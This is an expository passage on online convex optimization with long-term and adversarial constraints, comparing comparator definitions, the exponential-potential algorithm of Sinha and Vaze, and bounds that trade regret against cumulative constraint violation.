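A different compromise is to aim for a fraction of the best reward in hindsight. Suppose that constraint values lie between −1 and 1, that rewards are never negative, and that some decision satisfies every round's constraint with margin $\rho$. Stradi and colleagues explain that one can then mix the hindsight optimum, with weight $\rho/(1+\rho)$, and this safe decision, with weight $1/(1+\rho)$. Even in a round where the optimum violates the constraint by 1, the mixture's constraint value is at most

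$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot(-\rho) = 0.$$

The mixture therefore satisfies the constraint in every round, and the learner can compete with it. With a margin of 0.5, this guarantees the learner about a third of the best reward.

### Weaker comparators

Most later work kept regret as the goal and restricted the comparator instead. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) describes this move, from comparators that satisfy the constraint in total to comparators that satisfy it in every single round. In Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, there is a range of options in between. Their comparator $u$ has to satisfy the constraint in total over every window of $K$ consecutive rounds:

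$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+K-1} g_\tau(u) \le 0 \qquad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } T-K+1.$$

Setting $K = T$ gives the comparator of Mannor and colleagues, and setting $K = 1$ gives the round-wise feasible comparator.

The difference can be large. Suppose the machine's speed limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.6 for 500 rounds, then between 0.6 and 1 for the next 500. Its loss is still $-x$, so the best comparator is the fastest one allowed.

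| The comparator must satisfy the constraint | Best fixed speed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| in total over all 1,000 rounds | 0.6 | −600 |
| in total over every 10 consecutive rounds | 0.4 | −400 |
| in every round | 0.2 | −200 |

The whole-horizon comparator offsets violations in the first half with slack from the second. The windowed comparator can only use slack from nearby rounds, and the round-wise comparator must satisfy the constraints in every round.

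A longer window does not always allow a better comparator. In an example from Liakopoulos and colleagues, an advertiser may spend an average of 10 per round, and the price per unit is 10, 0 and 8 in three successive rounds. The largest constant purchase is 1 unit for $K = 1$, 2 units for $K = 2$, and 5/3 units for $K = 3$. Buying 2 units per round stays within budget in both two-round windows but costs 36 over all three rounds, when the budget is 30. The longer window is guaranteed to allow a comparator at least as good only when its length is a multiple of the shorter one's, because then it splits exactly into short windows.

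### Regret against a windowed comparator

Liakopoulos and colleagues use almost the same queue-based update as Neely and Yu, without Slater's condition. The obstacle is the sum $\sum_t Q_t\, g_t(u)$, where $Q_t$ is the queue. For a round-wise feasible comparator no term is positive. For a windowed comparator some terms can be, but the queue changes little within a window. If $Q_0$ is its length at the start of a window, then

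$$\sum_{t \in \text{window}} Q_t\, g_t(u) = Q_0 \sum_{t \in \text{window}} g_t(u) \;+ \sum_{t \in \text{window}} (Q_t - Q_0)\, g_t(u).$$

The first sum on the right is at most zero by assumption. In the second, $Q_t - Q_0$ is at most of order $K$ because the queue changes by a bounded amount per round, so the sum is at most of order $K^2$ per window, or $KT$ over all $T/K$ windows.

Dividing by the weight $V$ on the loss, as in the earlier drift-plus-penalty proof, gives

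$$\text{Regret}_T = O\!\left(\frac{KT}{V} + \sqrt{T}\right), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^T g_t(x_t) = O\!\left(\sqrt{VT}\right),$$

for any $V$ from $K$ up to, but not including, $T$. A larger $V$ lowers the regret bound and raises the violation bound. Both can be sublinear whenever $K$ grows more slowly than $T$. At $K = T$, the regret bound is sublinear only if $V$ grows faster than $T$, and then the violation bound is not, in line with the impossibility result.

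In *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that setting $V = K^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ makes both bounds of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, each bound is about 21,500 for a million rounds with windows of 10, or 0.02 per round. With windows of 1,000, it is 100,000, or 0.1 per round. The learner needs some idea of $K$ in advance to choose $V$.

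Braverman and colleagues study a learner with a hard budget. They divide the horizon into separate windows of $w$ rounds. The comparator can change its strategy from one window to the next, but it may spend at most a proportional share of the budget in each. Regret is then of order $T/\sqrt{w} + \sqrt{wT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound. Short windows increase the first term because the comparator can change strategy more often.

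Liakopoulos and colleagues bound the signed sum of violations. In general, no learner can guarantee both sublinear clipped violation and sublinear regret. Suppose each pair of rounds has one limit of 0.2 and one of 0.6, in an order decided by a coin toss. Ten consecutive rounds contain at most six low limits, so a steady speed of 0.36 is feasible over every such window. A learner with sublinear clipped violation has to stay near 0.2 in the first round of nearly every pair. It can then work out the second limit, which is 0.4 on average. Its average speed is therefore at most about 0.3, and its regret against the steady speed grows by at least about 0.06 per round.

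### Feasible in expectation

The comparator for random constraints does not belong in this ordering because its condition, $\mathbb{E}[g_t(u)] \le 0$, depends on the distribution of the constraints, not on the sequence the learner faces. With the random limit of 0.4 or 0.6, a speed of 0.5 meets this condition. But in about half of all runs the average limit is slightly below 0.5, so this speed is not feasible over the whole horizon. This comparator also relies on later slack to offset violations, but no opponent can time that slack when the draws are independent.

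Yu and colleagues point out that guarantees for adversarial constraints do not carry over to random constraints, even though an adversary could have chosen any sequence that occurs at random. These guarantees only cover comparators that satisfy the constraint with probability 1. For the machine with the random limit, the comparator then runs at a speed of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which increases its loss by 0.1 per round.

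Some papers use the same phrase for a different condition. In *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), a comparator that picks actions at random is feasible in expectation if its constraint value, averaged over its random choices, is at most zero in every round. This condition does fit the ordering, since it is stricter than feasibility over the whole horizon and looser than requiring every action the comparator might draw to satisfy the constraint.

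### When no decision satisfies every round

All regret bounds against a comparator that is feasible in every round assume that such a comparator exists, which is a stronger condition than each round having some allowed decision. Suppose a coin toss after each decision determines whether a machine should have run at 0.25 or slower, or at 0.75 or faster. Every round has an allowed speed, but any speed the learner chooses violates the constraint by at least 0.25 on average, so the expected total violation grows linearly with the number of rounds.

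Sinha and Vaze study what the learner can achieve under weaker assumptions, in a problem they call online constraint satisfaction. There are no losses, and the learner only tries to keep the interval measure small, which is the largest signed sum of constraint values over any run of consecutive rounds. Their algorithm keeps a queue $Q_i$ for each constraint $g_{t,i}$ and takes a gradient step on $\sum_i Q_i(t)\, g_{t,i}(x)$, with smaller steps when past gradients have been large.

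Each constraint needs its own queue because merging the constraints into their maximum no longer works. If one constraint's value is 1 in odd rounds and −1 in even rounds, and another's is the reverse, each sums to zero over two rounds, but their maximum is 1 in every round.

Sinha and Vaze assume in Theorem 4 that some fixed decision meets the windowed condition of Liakopoulos and colleagues for every constraint. The interval measure is then at most of order $\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ is the window length, which the learner does not need to know. The proof splits the horizon into windows as above to show that the squared queue is at most of order $ST$, and taking the square root gives the bound.

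For example, suppose a battery supplies the machine and some other equipment that uses 0.2 units per hour. A solar panel adds 1 unit per hour during the 12 hours of daylight. The constraint function is the net drain on the battery, $x + 0.2$ at night and $x - 0.8$ by day. No speed satisfies the constraint at night, but a steady speed of 0.3 balances over every 24 hours, so $S = 24$. The interval measure is the largest net drain over any stretch of time. Over a year of 8,760 hours, $\sqrt{ST}$ is about 459 units before constants, whereas the steady speed of 0.3 never drains more than 6 units. The average drain that the bound permits tends to zero, but the bound is little help in choosing the battery's size.

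Theorem 5 drops the assumption of feasibility altogether. For each fixed decision, take the largest signed sum of any constraint over any interval. The smallest such value among all decisions is $P_T F$, where $F$ again bounds the size of the constraint functions. So $P_T$ measures how much violation even the best fixed decision cannot avoid. The algorithm's interval measure is then at most of order

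$$P_T^{1/3}\, T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}.$$

The bound covers constraints that never provide slack, such as the requirement that a classifier make no errors when no fixed classifier is perfect. If the unavoidable violation stays constant as $T$ grows, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the bound is of order $T^{5/6}$. In the coin-toss example, both the unavoidable violation and the bound grow like $T$.

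The proof again uses windows, but their length is now a free choice. The queue can change more within a longer window, but shorter windows mean counting the comparator's unavoidable violation more often. A length of $P_T^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ balances the two effects.

### What is low regret worth?

A round-wise feasible comparator can perform so poorly that a learner can match it and still do badly. Suppose the machine's limit is 0.5 in 9,999 rounds and 0 in one round. The only speed that satisfies every constraint is 0, so a learner that never starts the machine has no regret and no violation. A learner that runs at 0.5 throughout would violate the constraint once, by 0.5, and have a total loss of −5,000. Both learners meet a guarantee of order $\sqrt{T}$ on regret and clipped violation.

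The adversary needs only one strict round to do this, and it can come at any time. Liakopoulos and colleagues therefore call regret guarantees against this comparator "fairly loose". In their simulations of an advertiser who buys space on one website at random prices, the round-wise comparator's loss was up to 85% worse than that of the whole-horizon comparator. The highest price in the run determines how much the round-wise comparator can buy. Longer runs tend to have a higher maximum price, so the gap widened with the horizon.

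The round-wise comparator is still the standard choice for adversarial constraints. It rules out the early violations that make the hindsight optimum unbeatable and lets the learner aim for low clipped violation. Aggarwal used it in September 2026 for constraints that the learner observes with noise.

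## How can regret and violation both be held to about √T?

Neely and Yu had bounded both regret and signed violation by order $\sqrt{T}$ for adversarial constraints, but only under Slater's condition. Without that condition, the best bound on the clipped sum was still of order $T^{3/4}$ in 2022. Guo and colleagues matched it that year with a new algorithm and noted that nobody knew whether a smaller bound on violation was possible with the same regret.

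Liakopoulos and colleagues had attributed the gap between the two results to Slater's condition. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze proved that the condition is unnecessary. Their algorithm keeps regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ and the clipped sum at order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. It also takes less computation than the algorithm of Guo and colleagues, which every round solves an optimization problem containing the constraint function.

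### The algorithm

The learner needs to know the horizon $T$, the diameter $D$ and the Lipschitz constant $G$. After playing $x_t$ and seeing both functions, it does four things:

1. It clips the constraint function and scales both functions down, to $\tilde f_t = f_t/(2GD)$ and $\tilde g_t = [g_t]_+/(2GD)$.
2. It adds the latest violation to a running total, $Q(t) = Q(t-1) + \tilde g_t(x_t)$, which starts at zero.
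3. It forms the combined loss $\hat f_t(x) = V \tilde f_t(x) + \Phi'(Q(t))\, \tilde g_t(x)$.
4. It takes one projected gradient step on the combined loss.

Here $\Phi$ is a potential function, an increasing convex function with $\Phi(0) = 0$. Its slope $\Phi'(Q(t))$ serves as the price on violation. Sinha and Vaze choose

$$V = 1, \qquad \Phi(x) = e^{\lambda x} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{T}},$$

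so the price is $\lambda e^{\lambda Q(t)}$. Since the running total counts only clipped violations, the price never falls.

The step size comes from AdaGrad, a 2011 method by Duchi, Hazan and Singer:

$$\eta_t = \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\sum_{\tau=1}^t \|\nabla_\tau\|^2}},$$

where $\nabla_\tau$ is the gradient of the combined loss in round $\tau$. Steep gradients shrink the steps, so a high price does not throw the decision far past the boundary. The regret of AdaGrad is at most $\sqrt{2}\,D\sqrt{\sum_\tau \|\nabla_\tau\|^2}$, and the learner does not have to know in advance how steep the functions will get.

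### One inequality for both totals

The tangent to a convex function lies below it, so one round raises the potential by at most

$$\Phi(Q(t)) - \Phi(Q(t-1)) \le \Phi'(Q(t))\, \tilde g_t(x_t).$$

Now let $u$ be a decision that satisfies the constraint in every round, and add $V(\tilde f_t(x_t) - \tilde f_t(u))$ to both sides. Since $\tilde g_t(u) = 0$, the right side becomes exactly $\hat f_t(x_t) - \hat f_t(u)$. Summing over the rounds gives

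$$\Phi(Q(t)) + V\,\text{Regret}_t \le \text{Regret}'_t ,$$

where $\text{Regret}_t$ is the regret on the scaled losses and $\text{Regret}'_t$ is the regret on the combined losses. The right side belongs to an ordinary online problem without constraints, so any bound for such problems applies to it.

After the scaling, the combined loss in round $\tau$ has a slope of at most $(V + \Phi'(Q(\tau)))/(2D)$. Putting this into the AdaGrad bound gives

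$$\text{Regret}'_t \le V\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^t \Phi'(Q(\tau))^2} \le V\sqrt{t} + \Phi'(Q(t))\sqrt{t}.$$

The last step replaces every price in the sum with the latest one, which is the highest because the price never falls. With $V = 1$ and the exponential potential, the central inequality becomes

$$\text{Regret}_t + \big(1 - \lambda\sqrt{t}\big)\, e^{\lambda Q(t)} \le \sqrt{t} + 1 .$$

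Setting $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$ keeps the bracket at or above 1/2 in every round. The exponential term is then positive, and dropping it bounds the regret by $\sqrt{t} + 1$.

For the violation, the proof again uses a crude bound on negative regret. The learner can gain at most 1/2 per round on the scaled losses, so regret is at least $-t/2$. At the end of the game,

$$\tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q(T)} \le \sqrt{T} + 1 + \tfrac{T}{2} \le 1 + 2T, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad Q(T) \le 2\sqrt{T}\,\ln\big(2(1+2T)\big).$$

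Multiplying by $2GD$ undoes the scaling and gives Theorem 1 of Sinha and Vaze:

$$\text{Regret}_t \le 2GD(\sqrt{t} + 1) \ \text{ for every } t \le T, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^T [g_t(x_t)]_+ \le 4GD\,\ln\big(2(1+2T)\big)\sqrt{T}.$$

Both rates match a lower bound in the same paper up to the logarithm. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) later showed how to reduce the violation by accepting more regret.

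For the machine with limit 0.5 and $T = 10{,}000$, the theorem caps regret at 202 and the clipped sum at about 4,240, when the largest possible clipped sum is 5,000. The penalty weight starts at 0.005, and the algorithm slows the machine only once the weight exceeds 1, which takes a clipped sum of about 2,120. The machine therefore runs at full speed until about round 4,240. Its speed then drops to the limit within about 300 rounds and stays close to it. The clipped sum ends at about 2,200, about half the theorem's bound. The method of Yi and colleagues had a clipped sum of 0.03 on the same task, but it was designed for a constraint that never changes.

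### Why an exponential potential?

The proof up to the exponential works for any potential, and it gives

$$\Phi(Q) + V\,\text{Regret}_T \le \Phi'(Q)\sqrt{T} + V\sqrt{T}.$$

This inequality limits how fast the potential can grow, because regret stays at order $\sqrt{T}$ only if $\Phi'(Q)\sqrt{T}$ does not exceed $\Phi(Q)$ by much. But a slowly growing potential gives a poor violation bound. Negative regret can let $\Phi(Q)$ reach order $VT$, and the slower $\Phi$ grows, the larger $Q$ is when this happens.

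With $\Phi(x) = x^2$, for example, $2Q\sqrt{T} - Q^2$ can be as large as $T$, so regret may reach $\sqrt{T} + T/V$. Keeping this at order $\sqrt{T}$ requires a $V$ of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. Then $Q^2$ can be of order $T^{3/2}$, and the violation bound is $T^{3/4}$ once more. Higher powers do better:

| Potential | Weight $V$ on the loss | Regret bound | Violation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
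| $x^3$ | $T$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| $x^4$ | $T^{3/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{5/8}$ |
| $e^{x/(2\sqrt{T})} - 1$ | 1 | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}\log T$ |

When $\Phi$ is a power function of degree $p$, the violation exponent is $1/2 + 1/(2p)$, which approaches 1/2 as $p$ grows. An exponential $\Phi$ reaches 1/2 directly. Its slope times $\sqrt{T}$ is always half of $\Phi + 1$, so $\Phi$ offsets the extra regret however large $Q$ becomes. Regret can be negative by an amount of order $T$, but that amount enters the violation bound only inside a logarithm.

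Yu and colleagues point out that the argument also depends on the clipping. Without it, the running total could fall, so the latest penalty weight might not be the highest, and we could not replace the earlier weights with it in the proof. Clipping also makes the comparator's penalty zero in every round. The looser comparator used with random constraints does not always have zero penalty, which is why they needed a regularizer there.

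### Strongly convex losses

When the losses are strongly convex with curvature at least $\alpha$, gradient descent with steps proportional to $1/t$ has a better regret bound. Applied to the combined losses, without the scaling by $2GD$, it gives

$$\text{Regret}'_t \le \frac{G^2}{\alpha}\,(1 + \ln t)\left(V + \frac{\Phi'(Q(t))^2}{V}\right).$$

The slope of the potential now appears squared. That suits the quadratic $\Phi(x) = x^2$, whose squared slope is $4\Phi$. Sinha and Vaze set $V = 8G^2(1 + \ln T)/\alpha$, so that half of $Q^2$ is enough to cancel the price term. What remains is

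$$\tfrac12 Q(t)^2 + V\,\text{Regret}_t \le \frac{VG^2}{\alpha}\,(1+\ln t).$$

Regret is therefore at most $(G^2/\alpha)(1 + \ln t)$. Since it is also at least $-GDt$, the clipped sum is of order $\sqrt{T\log T/\alpha}$. Guo and colleagues had already proved the same rates in $T$ for strongly convex losses, so the gain here is in computation.

If the regret against the best feasible comparator is nonnegative, the same inequality limits the clipped sum to order $\log T/\alpha$. This is a large improvement, but the condition is hard to guarantee. Sinha and Vaze give examples of adversaries against whom regret can't be negative, such as one that uses the same loss function in every round. Those examples compare the learner with its own average decision, which may violate the constraints in the constrained game and so not qualify as a comparator.

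### A test on credit card fraud

Sinha and Vaze tested the algorithm on a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The learner sees one transaction at a time and predicts the probability $\hat y$ that it is a fraud, then finds out the answer. A classifier that called everything legitimate would be right more than 99.8% of the time, so plain accuracy is useless here. They instead put the legitimate transactions into the loss and the frauds into the constraint:

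$$f_t = -\log(1 - \hat y_t) \ \text{ if legitimate}, \qquad g_t = -\log \hat y_t \ \text{ if fraudulent},$$

with each function equal to zero otherwise. The constraint function is never negative, so Slater's condition fails.

The classifier was a small neural network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of ten units, starting from random weights. Sinha and Vaze varied $\lambda$ to trade missed frauds against false alarms, and plotted the share of frauds caught against the share of legitimate transactions flagged. The area under this curve, the ROC curve, was about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing.

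They also plotted one run's cumulative violation, which grew more slowly than the number of transactions and stayed in the hundreds. For scale, a classifier that gave every transaction a 50% chance of being fraudulent would accumulate a violation of 341.

Theorem 1 does not cover this experiment, because the loss and constraint are not convex functions of a neural network's weights. The assumption that a feasible decision exists is also doubtful, because satisfying the constraint means giving every fraud a probability of exactly 1, which a network with a sigmoid output can only approach. The result is evidence that the method can be useful where the theorem does not apply, though Sinha and Vaze did not run competing algorithms on the same data.

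### Without a known horizon

The violation penalty and the violation bound in Theorem 1 both depend on $T$. After 100 rounds of a 10,000-round game, the bound is still the one for 10,000 rounds. A learner that does not know $T$ can restart with longer and longer planned horizons, but it discards what it has learned each time.

Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, let $\lambda$ shrink over time instead. This creates a problem for the proof, because a smaller $\lambda_t$ lowers the potential even when the running total stays the same. They compensate by multiplying the old total by $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ before adding each new violation, which gives

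$$\lambda_t\, Q(t) = \lambda_{t-1}\, Q(t-1) + \lambda_t\, \tilde g_t(x_t).$$

Now neither $\lambda_t Q(t)$ nor the potential ever decreases. $Q(t)$ is at least as large as the scaled violation so far, so an upper bound on $Q(t)$ still bounds the violation.

The proof also needs the sum of all $\lambda_t^2$ to stay below 1/4. A $\lambda_t$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ would not do, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit. Sarkar and Sinha therefore make $\lambda_t$ slightly smaller, which adds logarithmic factors to the violation bound. For every $t$,

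$$\text{Regret}_t \le 2GD(\sqrt{t}+1), \qquad \sum_{\tau=1}^t [g_\tau(x_\tau)]_+ \le 8GD\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\ln t + 1}\,\big(\ln(\ln t + 1) + 1\big)\ln 4t .$$

The assumptions are those of Theorem 1, except that the horizon need not be known. At $t = 10{,}000$, the violation bound is about 21 times that of Theorem 1. In simulations of choosing network routes under delay limits, however, the new algorithm did better than both the restarting version and the original run with a known horizon.

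Yu and colleagues removed the extra factors in 2026 by using clipped constraints in their regularized algorithm for random constraints. The resulting algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and a clipped sum of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. For strongly convex losses, regret falls to order $\log T$ while the violation bound stays the same. The learner must know $G$, $D$ and a bound on the constraint values, but does not need to know the horizon $T$ in advance.

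### With predictions

Losses and constraints are often partly predictable. In *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, the learner predicts the gradients of the next loss and the next clipped constraint before it decides. The total prediction error for the losses is

$$\mathcal{E}_T(f) = \sum_{t=1}^T \|\nabla f_t(x_t) - p_t(x_t)\|^2 ,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted gradient, and $\mathcal{E}_T(g^+)$ is the same quantity for the clipped constraints. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_T(f)}$ and the clipped sum of order $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_T(g^+)}\log T$. Useless predictions have errors of order $T$, which gives the rates of Theorem 1 again. If the total errors are only of order $\sqrt{T}$, regret falls to order $T^{1/4}$ and violation to order $T^{1/4}\log T$.

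The algorithm again needs a decision that satisfies every constraint. Its $\lambda$ also depends on the total error of the constraint predictions, which the learner cannot know in advance. Restarting the algorithm removes the need to know this total but adds another logarithmic factor. Sarkar and Sinha avoid the restarts with the same shrinking $\lambda_t$ as before, and their bounds have the same form up to logarithmic factors.

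This method also assumes that the predicted gradients change gradually as the decision moves. The slope of a clipped constraint jumps from zero to a positive value at the boundary, so even a learner that knows a fixed constraint perfectly cannot in general use the method to make the violation logarithmic. It can if it chooses probabilities over a finite list of options and one option always satisfies the constraint. The learner then clips each option's constraint value separately, which makes the penalty linear in the probabilities and removes the jump in slope.

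### With noisy constraint values

Everything so far assumes that the learner sees exactly how far it broke the constraint. Aggarwal instead gives it three noisy measurements per round: the loss gradient, the constraint gradient, and the constraint value. Each is correct on average, and the learner knows bounds on the size of the gradients and the variance of the noise.

Clipping noisy measurements would make the running total keep growing even for a learner that never broke the constraint. If the true constraint value is 0 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the clipped measurement averages about $0.4\sigma$.

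Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, therefore adds up signed measurements and resets the balance to zero whenever it goes negative. It truncates extreme measurements and fixes the price before each new measurement arrives, so the noise cannot influence both at once. It also subtracts a small regularizer from the balance, as Yu and colleagues do. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and its expected interval measure is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. LEDGER requires that some decision satisfy every constraint, but not that it do so with a margin.

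The logarithm is unavoidable under Gaussian noise for any algorithm with worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Two versions of the machine show why a comparable bound on the clipped sum is impossible. In the first, the limit is always 0.5, but the measured violation is 0.1 too high or too low at random. In the second, the measurements are exact, but the limit is 0.4 or 0.6 at random. The learner receives the same data in both cases. A speed of 0.5 is ideal in the first case but adds 0.05 per round to the expected clipped sum in the second. A speed of 0.4 is safe in both but has regret of 0.1 per round in the first. The best compromise is a speed of about 0.467, which has regret of 0.033 per round in the first case and expected violation of 0.033 per round in the second.

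This example relies on the learner not knowing the noise distribution, but knowing it helps only a little. Aggarwal proves that even when the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the larger of expected regret and the expected clipped sum is at least of order $T(\log\log T/\log T)^2$ in the worst case. This rules out any bound of order $T^{0.99}$ on both.

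## Can total violation be kept below √T?

The exponential-potential algorithm holds both regret and the clipped sum to about $\sqrt{T}$. No learner can guarantee less regret than that, even without constraints. This limit on regret doesn't establish that violation must grow as fast, but until 2026 most researchers in the field thought it had to.

The main evidence that total violation cannot be kept below $\sqrt{T}$ was Theorem 3 of Sinha and Vaze (2024). By this theorem, for any algorithm there is a problem on which regret and total violation, with negative terms clipped to zero, are both at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. But the theorem requires decisions to have at least as many coordinates as there are rounds.

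In the proof, a decision has $T$ coordinates, each between 0 and $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the diameter is 1. In round $t$ the adversary restricts only coordinate $t$, tossing a coin to decide whether it must be at most $1/(4\sqrt{T})$ or at least $3/(4\sqrt{T})$. Whatever value the learner has picked, its expected violation is at least $1/(4\sqrt{T})$, so the expected total over $T$ rounds is at least $\sqrt{T}/4$. The loss is the coordinate's distance from the boundary value, so the expected total loss is also at least $\sqrt{T}/4$. A comparator that knows all the coin tosses sets every coordinate to its boundary value and has no loss or violation.

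The learner does badly here because each coordinate matters in only one round, so it never gets to use what it learns. If the number of coordinates is fixed at $d$, the adversary runs out of new ones after $d$ rounds, and the same argument gives a violation of only order $\sqrt{d}$. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, combine this with the standard lower bound on regret by using half the coordinates for each. Any learner then faces regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of order $\sqrt{d}$ on the same problem. With ten coordinates and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the lower bound on violation is about 3, while the upper bound of $\sqrt{T}\log T$ is about 14,000.

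A better analysis of the exponential-potential algorithm cannot close this gap. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) shows that the algorithm's violation can be of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, even with one coordinate and a fixed loss and constraint. The machine with limit 0.5 is an example, because the algorithm does not slow it down until the clipped sum reaches $4\sqrt{T}\ln(2\sqrt{T})$.

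### Less violation for more regret

In 2025 Sinha and Vaze kept total violation below $\sqrt{T}$ by accepting more regret. They start with a special case in which the learner divides its weight among $N$ fixed options, called experts, and the losses and constraints are linear in the weights. Up to logarithmic factors in $T$, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N} + T^{\beta}$ and violation of order $T^{1-\beta}\ln N$, where the user picks $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

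To apply this to a general decision set, one can lay a fine grid over the set and treat every grid point as an expert. A grid with spacing of order $1/T$ in $d$ dimensions has about $T^d$ points, so $\ln N$ is about $d\ln T$. Again up to logarithms, the result is

$$\text{Regret}_T = O\big(\sqrt{dT} + T^{\beta}\big), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}[g_t(x_t)]_+ = O\big(d\,T^{1-\beta}\big).$$

Setting $\beta = 1/2$ keeps both regret and violation at order $\sqrt{T}$. With $\beta = 3/4$, violation falls to order $T^{1/4}$ and regret rises to order $T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and $d$, this gives a violation of 10 and a regret of 1,000, instead of 100 for each. Sinha and Vaze consider this trade-off especially important in safety-critical applications.

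The obstacle is computation, because the learner has to update a weight for every grid point in every round. That is about 10,000 weights for the machine and 100 million for a decision with two coordinates. If the slopes of the functions change at a rate of at most $M$, a gradient method can replace the grid. The bounds then become $\sqrt{MT} + T^{\beta}$ for regret and $M\,T^{1-\beta}$ for total violation.

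### Projecting onto every constraint so far

Vaze and Sinha's own algorithm lowers the violation without raising the regret. Let $S_t$ be the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint from round 1 to round $t$. After round $t$ the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss and projects onto this set:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S_t}\big(x_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(x_t)\big), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{t}}.$$

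The step size does not depend on $T$, so the learner does not need to know the horizon. The usual gradient descent argument still gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, because the comparator satisfies every constraint and therefore belongs to every $S_t$, so projecting onto $S_t$ never moves the learner farther from it.

The sets are nested because a new constraint can only remove decisions. The learner's decision $x_t$ lies in $S_{t-1}$, so it violates the constraint of round $t$ only if it lies outside $S_t$. The violation is then at most $G$ times the distance from $x_t$ to $S_t$, since $g_t$ is at most zero at the nearest point of $S_t$ and changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance.

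If the machine starts at full speed with a constant limit of 0.5, it breaks the limit once, by 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. The exponential-potential algorithm had a clipped sum of about 2,200 on this task. Even if the limits keep changing, the clipped sum is at most $GD$ for any horizon. This is because the speeds that remain allowed form an interval that starts no longer than $D$, and each violation shortens it by at least the size of the overshoot.

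Vaze and Sinha extend this reasoning to sets $S_t$ that are all boxes aligned with the same axes. If a constraint leaves the learner a distance $r$ outside the new box, at least one side of the box has become shorter by at least $r/\sqrt{d}$. There are $d$ sides of length at most $D$, so the distances add up to at most $d^{3/2}D$. The same bound holds when the sets are all balls.

For other shapes, Vaze and Sinha prove a bound that depends on the shapes of the sets and the distances between them, but that bound has no upper limit that holds in every case. Their full method therefore switches to the exponential-potential algorithm if the violation gets too large. This guarantees that the violation is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

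The difficulty comes from combining losses with constraints. If there are no losses and the learner only projects, each projection onto $S_t$ brings the learner closer to every point of $S_t, including all the points it will visit later. Such a path is called self-contracted, and in a bounded region its length is bounded regardless of the number of steps. Constraints alone therefore cause only a constant amount of violation in any fixed dimension.

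For this problem without losses, the best possible total violation is nearly known. Sinha and Vaze note that the learner can keep it at order $\sqrt{d\log d}$ by playing the Steiner point, a kind of centre, of the latest set. No learner can get below order $\sqrt{d}$, by the coin-toss argument. But when there are losses, the best decision may lie on the boundary of the set, and a learner that stays near the centre can have linear regret. A learner that follows the losses instead may keep returning to parts of the boundary that the next constraint removes.

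### Area and perimeter in two dimensions

In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues proved that in two dimensions, Vaze and Sinha's projection algorithm keeps the clipped sum of violations to at most order $T^{1/3}$. They did this by measuring how much of the allowed set each violation removes.

Suppose a new constraint cuts off $x_t$, and let $p$ be the distance from $x_t$ to its projection onto $S_t$. Draw the line through the projected point at right angles to the direction of the projection. All of $S_t$ lies on the far side of this line. Let $w$ be the length of the part of the line inside the old set $S_{t-1}$. The ends of this segment and $x_t$ form a triangle of height $p$ and base $w$. The triangle lies inside the old set and outside the new one, so

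$$\text{area removed} \ge \tfrac12\, p\,w .$$

The perimeter shrinks as well, because the old boundary has to go around $x_t$, while the new one can take the shortcut along the line. Balasundaram and colleagues show that

$$\text{perimeter removed} \ge \sqrt{p^2 + \tfrac{w^2}{4}} - \tfrac{w}{2}.$$

If $w$ is small, the learner was at a sharp corner, and the perimeter falls by almost $p$. If $w$ is large, the perimeter may fall by only about $p^2/w$, but the triangle has a large area. The least damaging cut for the set is one with $w$ near $\sqrt{pD}$, where both losses are moderate. Even then,

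$$\max\Big(\text{perimeter removed},\; \frac{2}{D}\cdot\text{area removed}\Big) \ge \frac{p^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2D}} .$$

For example, with $D = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, the worst width is about 0.1. The cut then removes about 0.001 from the perimeter and 0.0005 from the area.

A set of diameter $D$ has a perimeter of at most $\pi D$ and an area of at most $\pi D^2/4$. Adding up all rounds therefore gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_t^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2D}} \le \pi D + \frac{2}{D}\cdot\frac{\pi D^2}{4} = \frac{3\pi D}{2},$$

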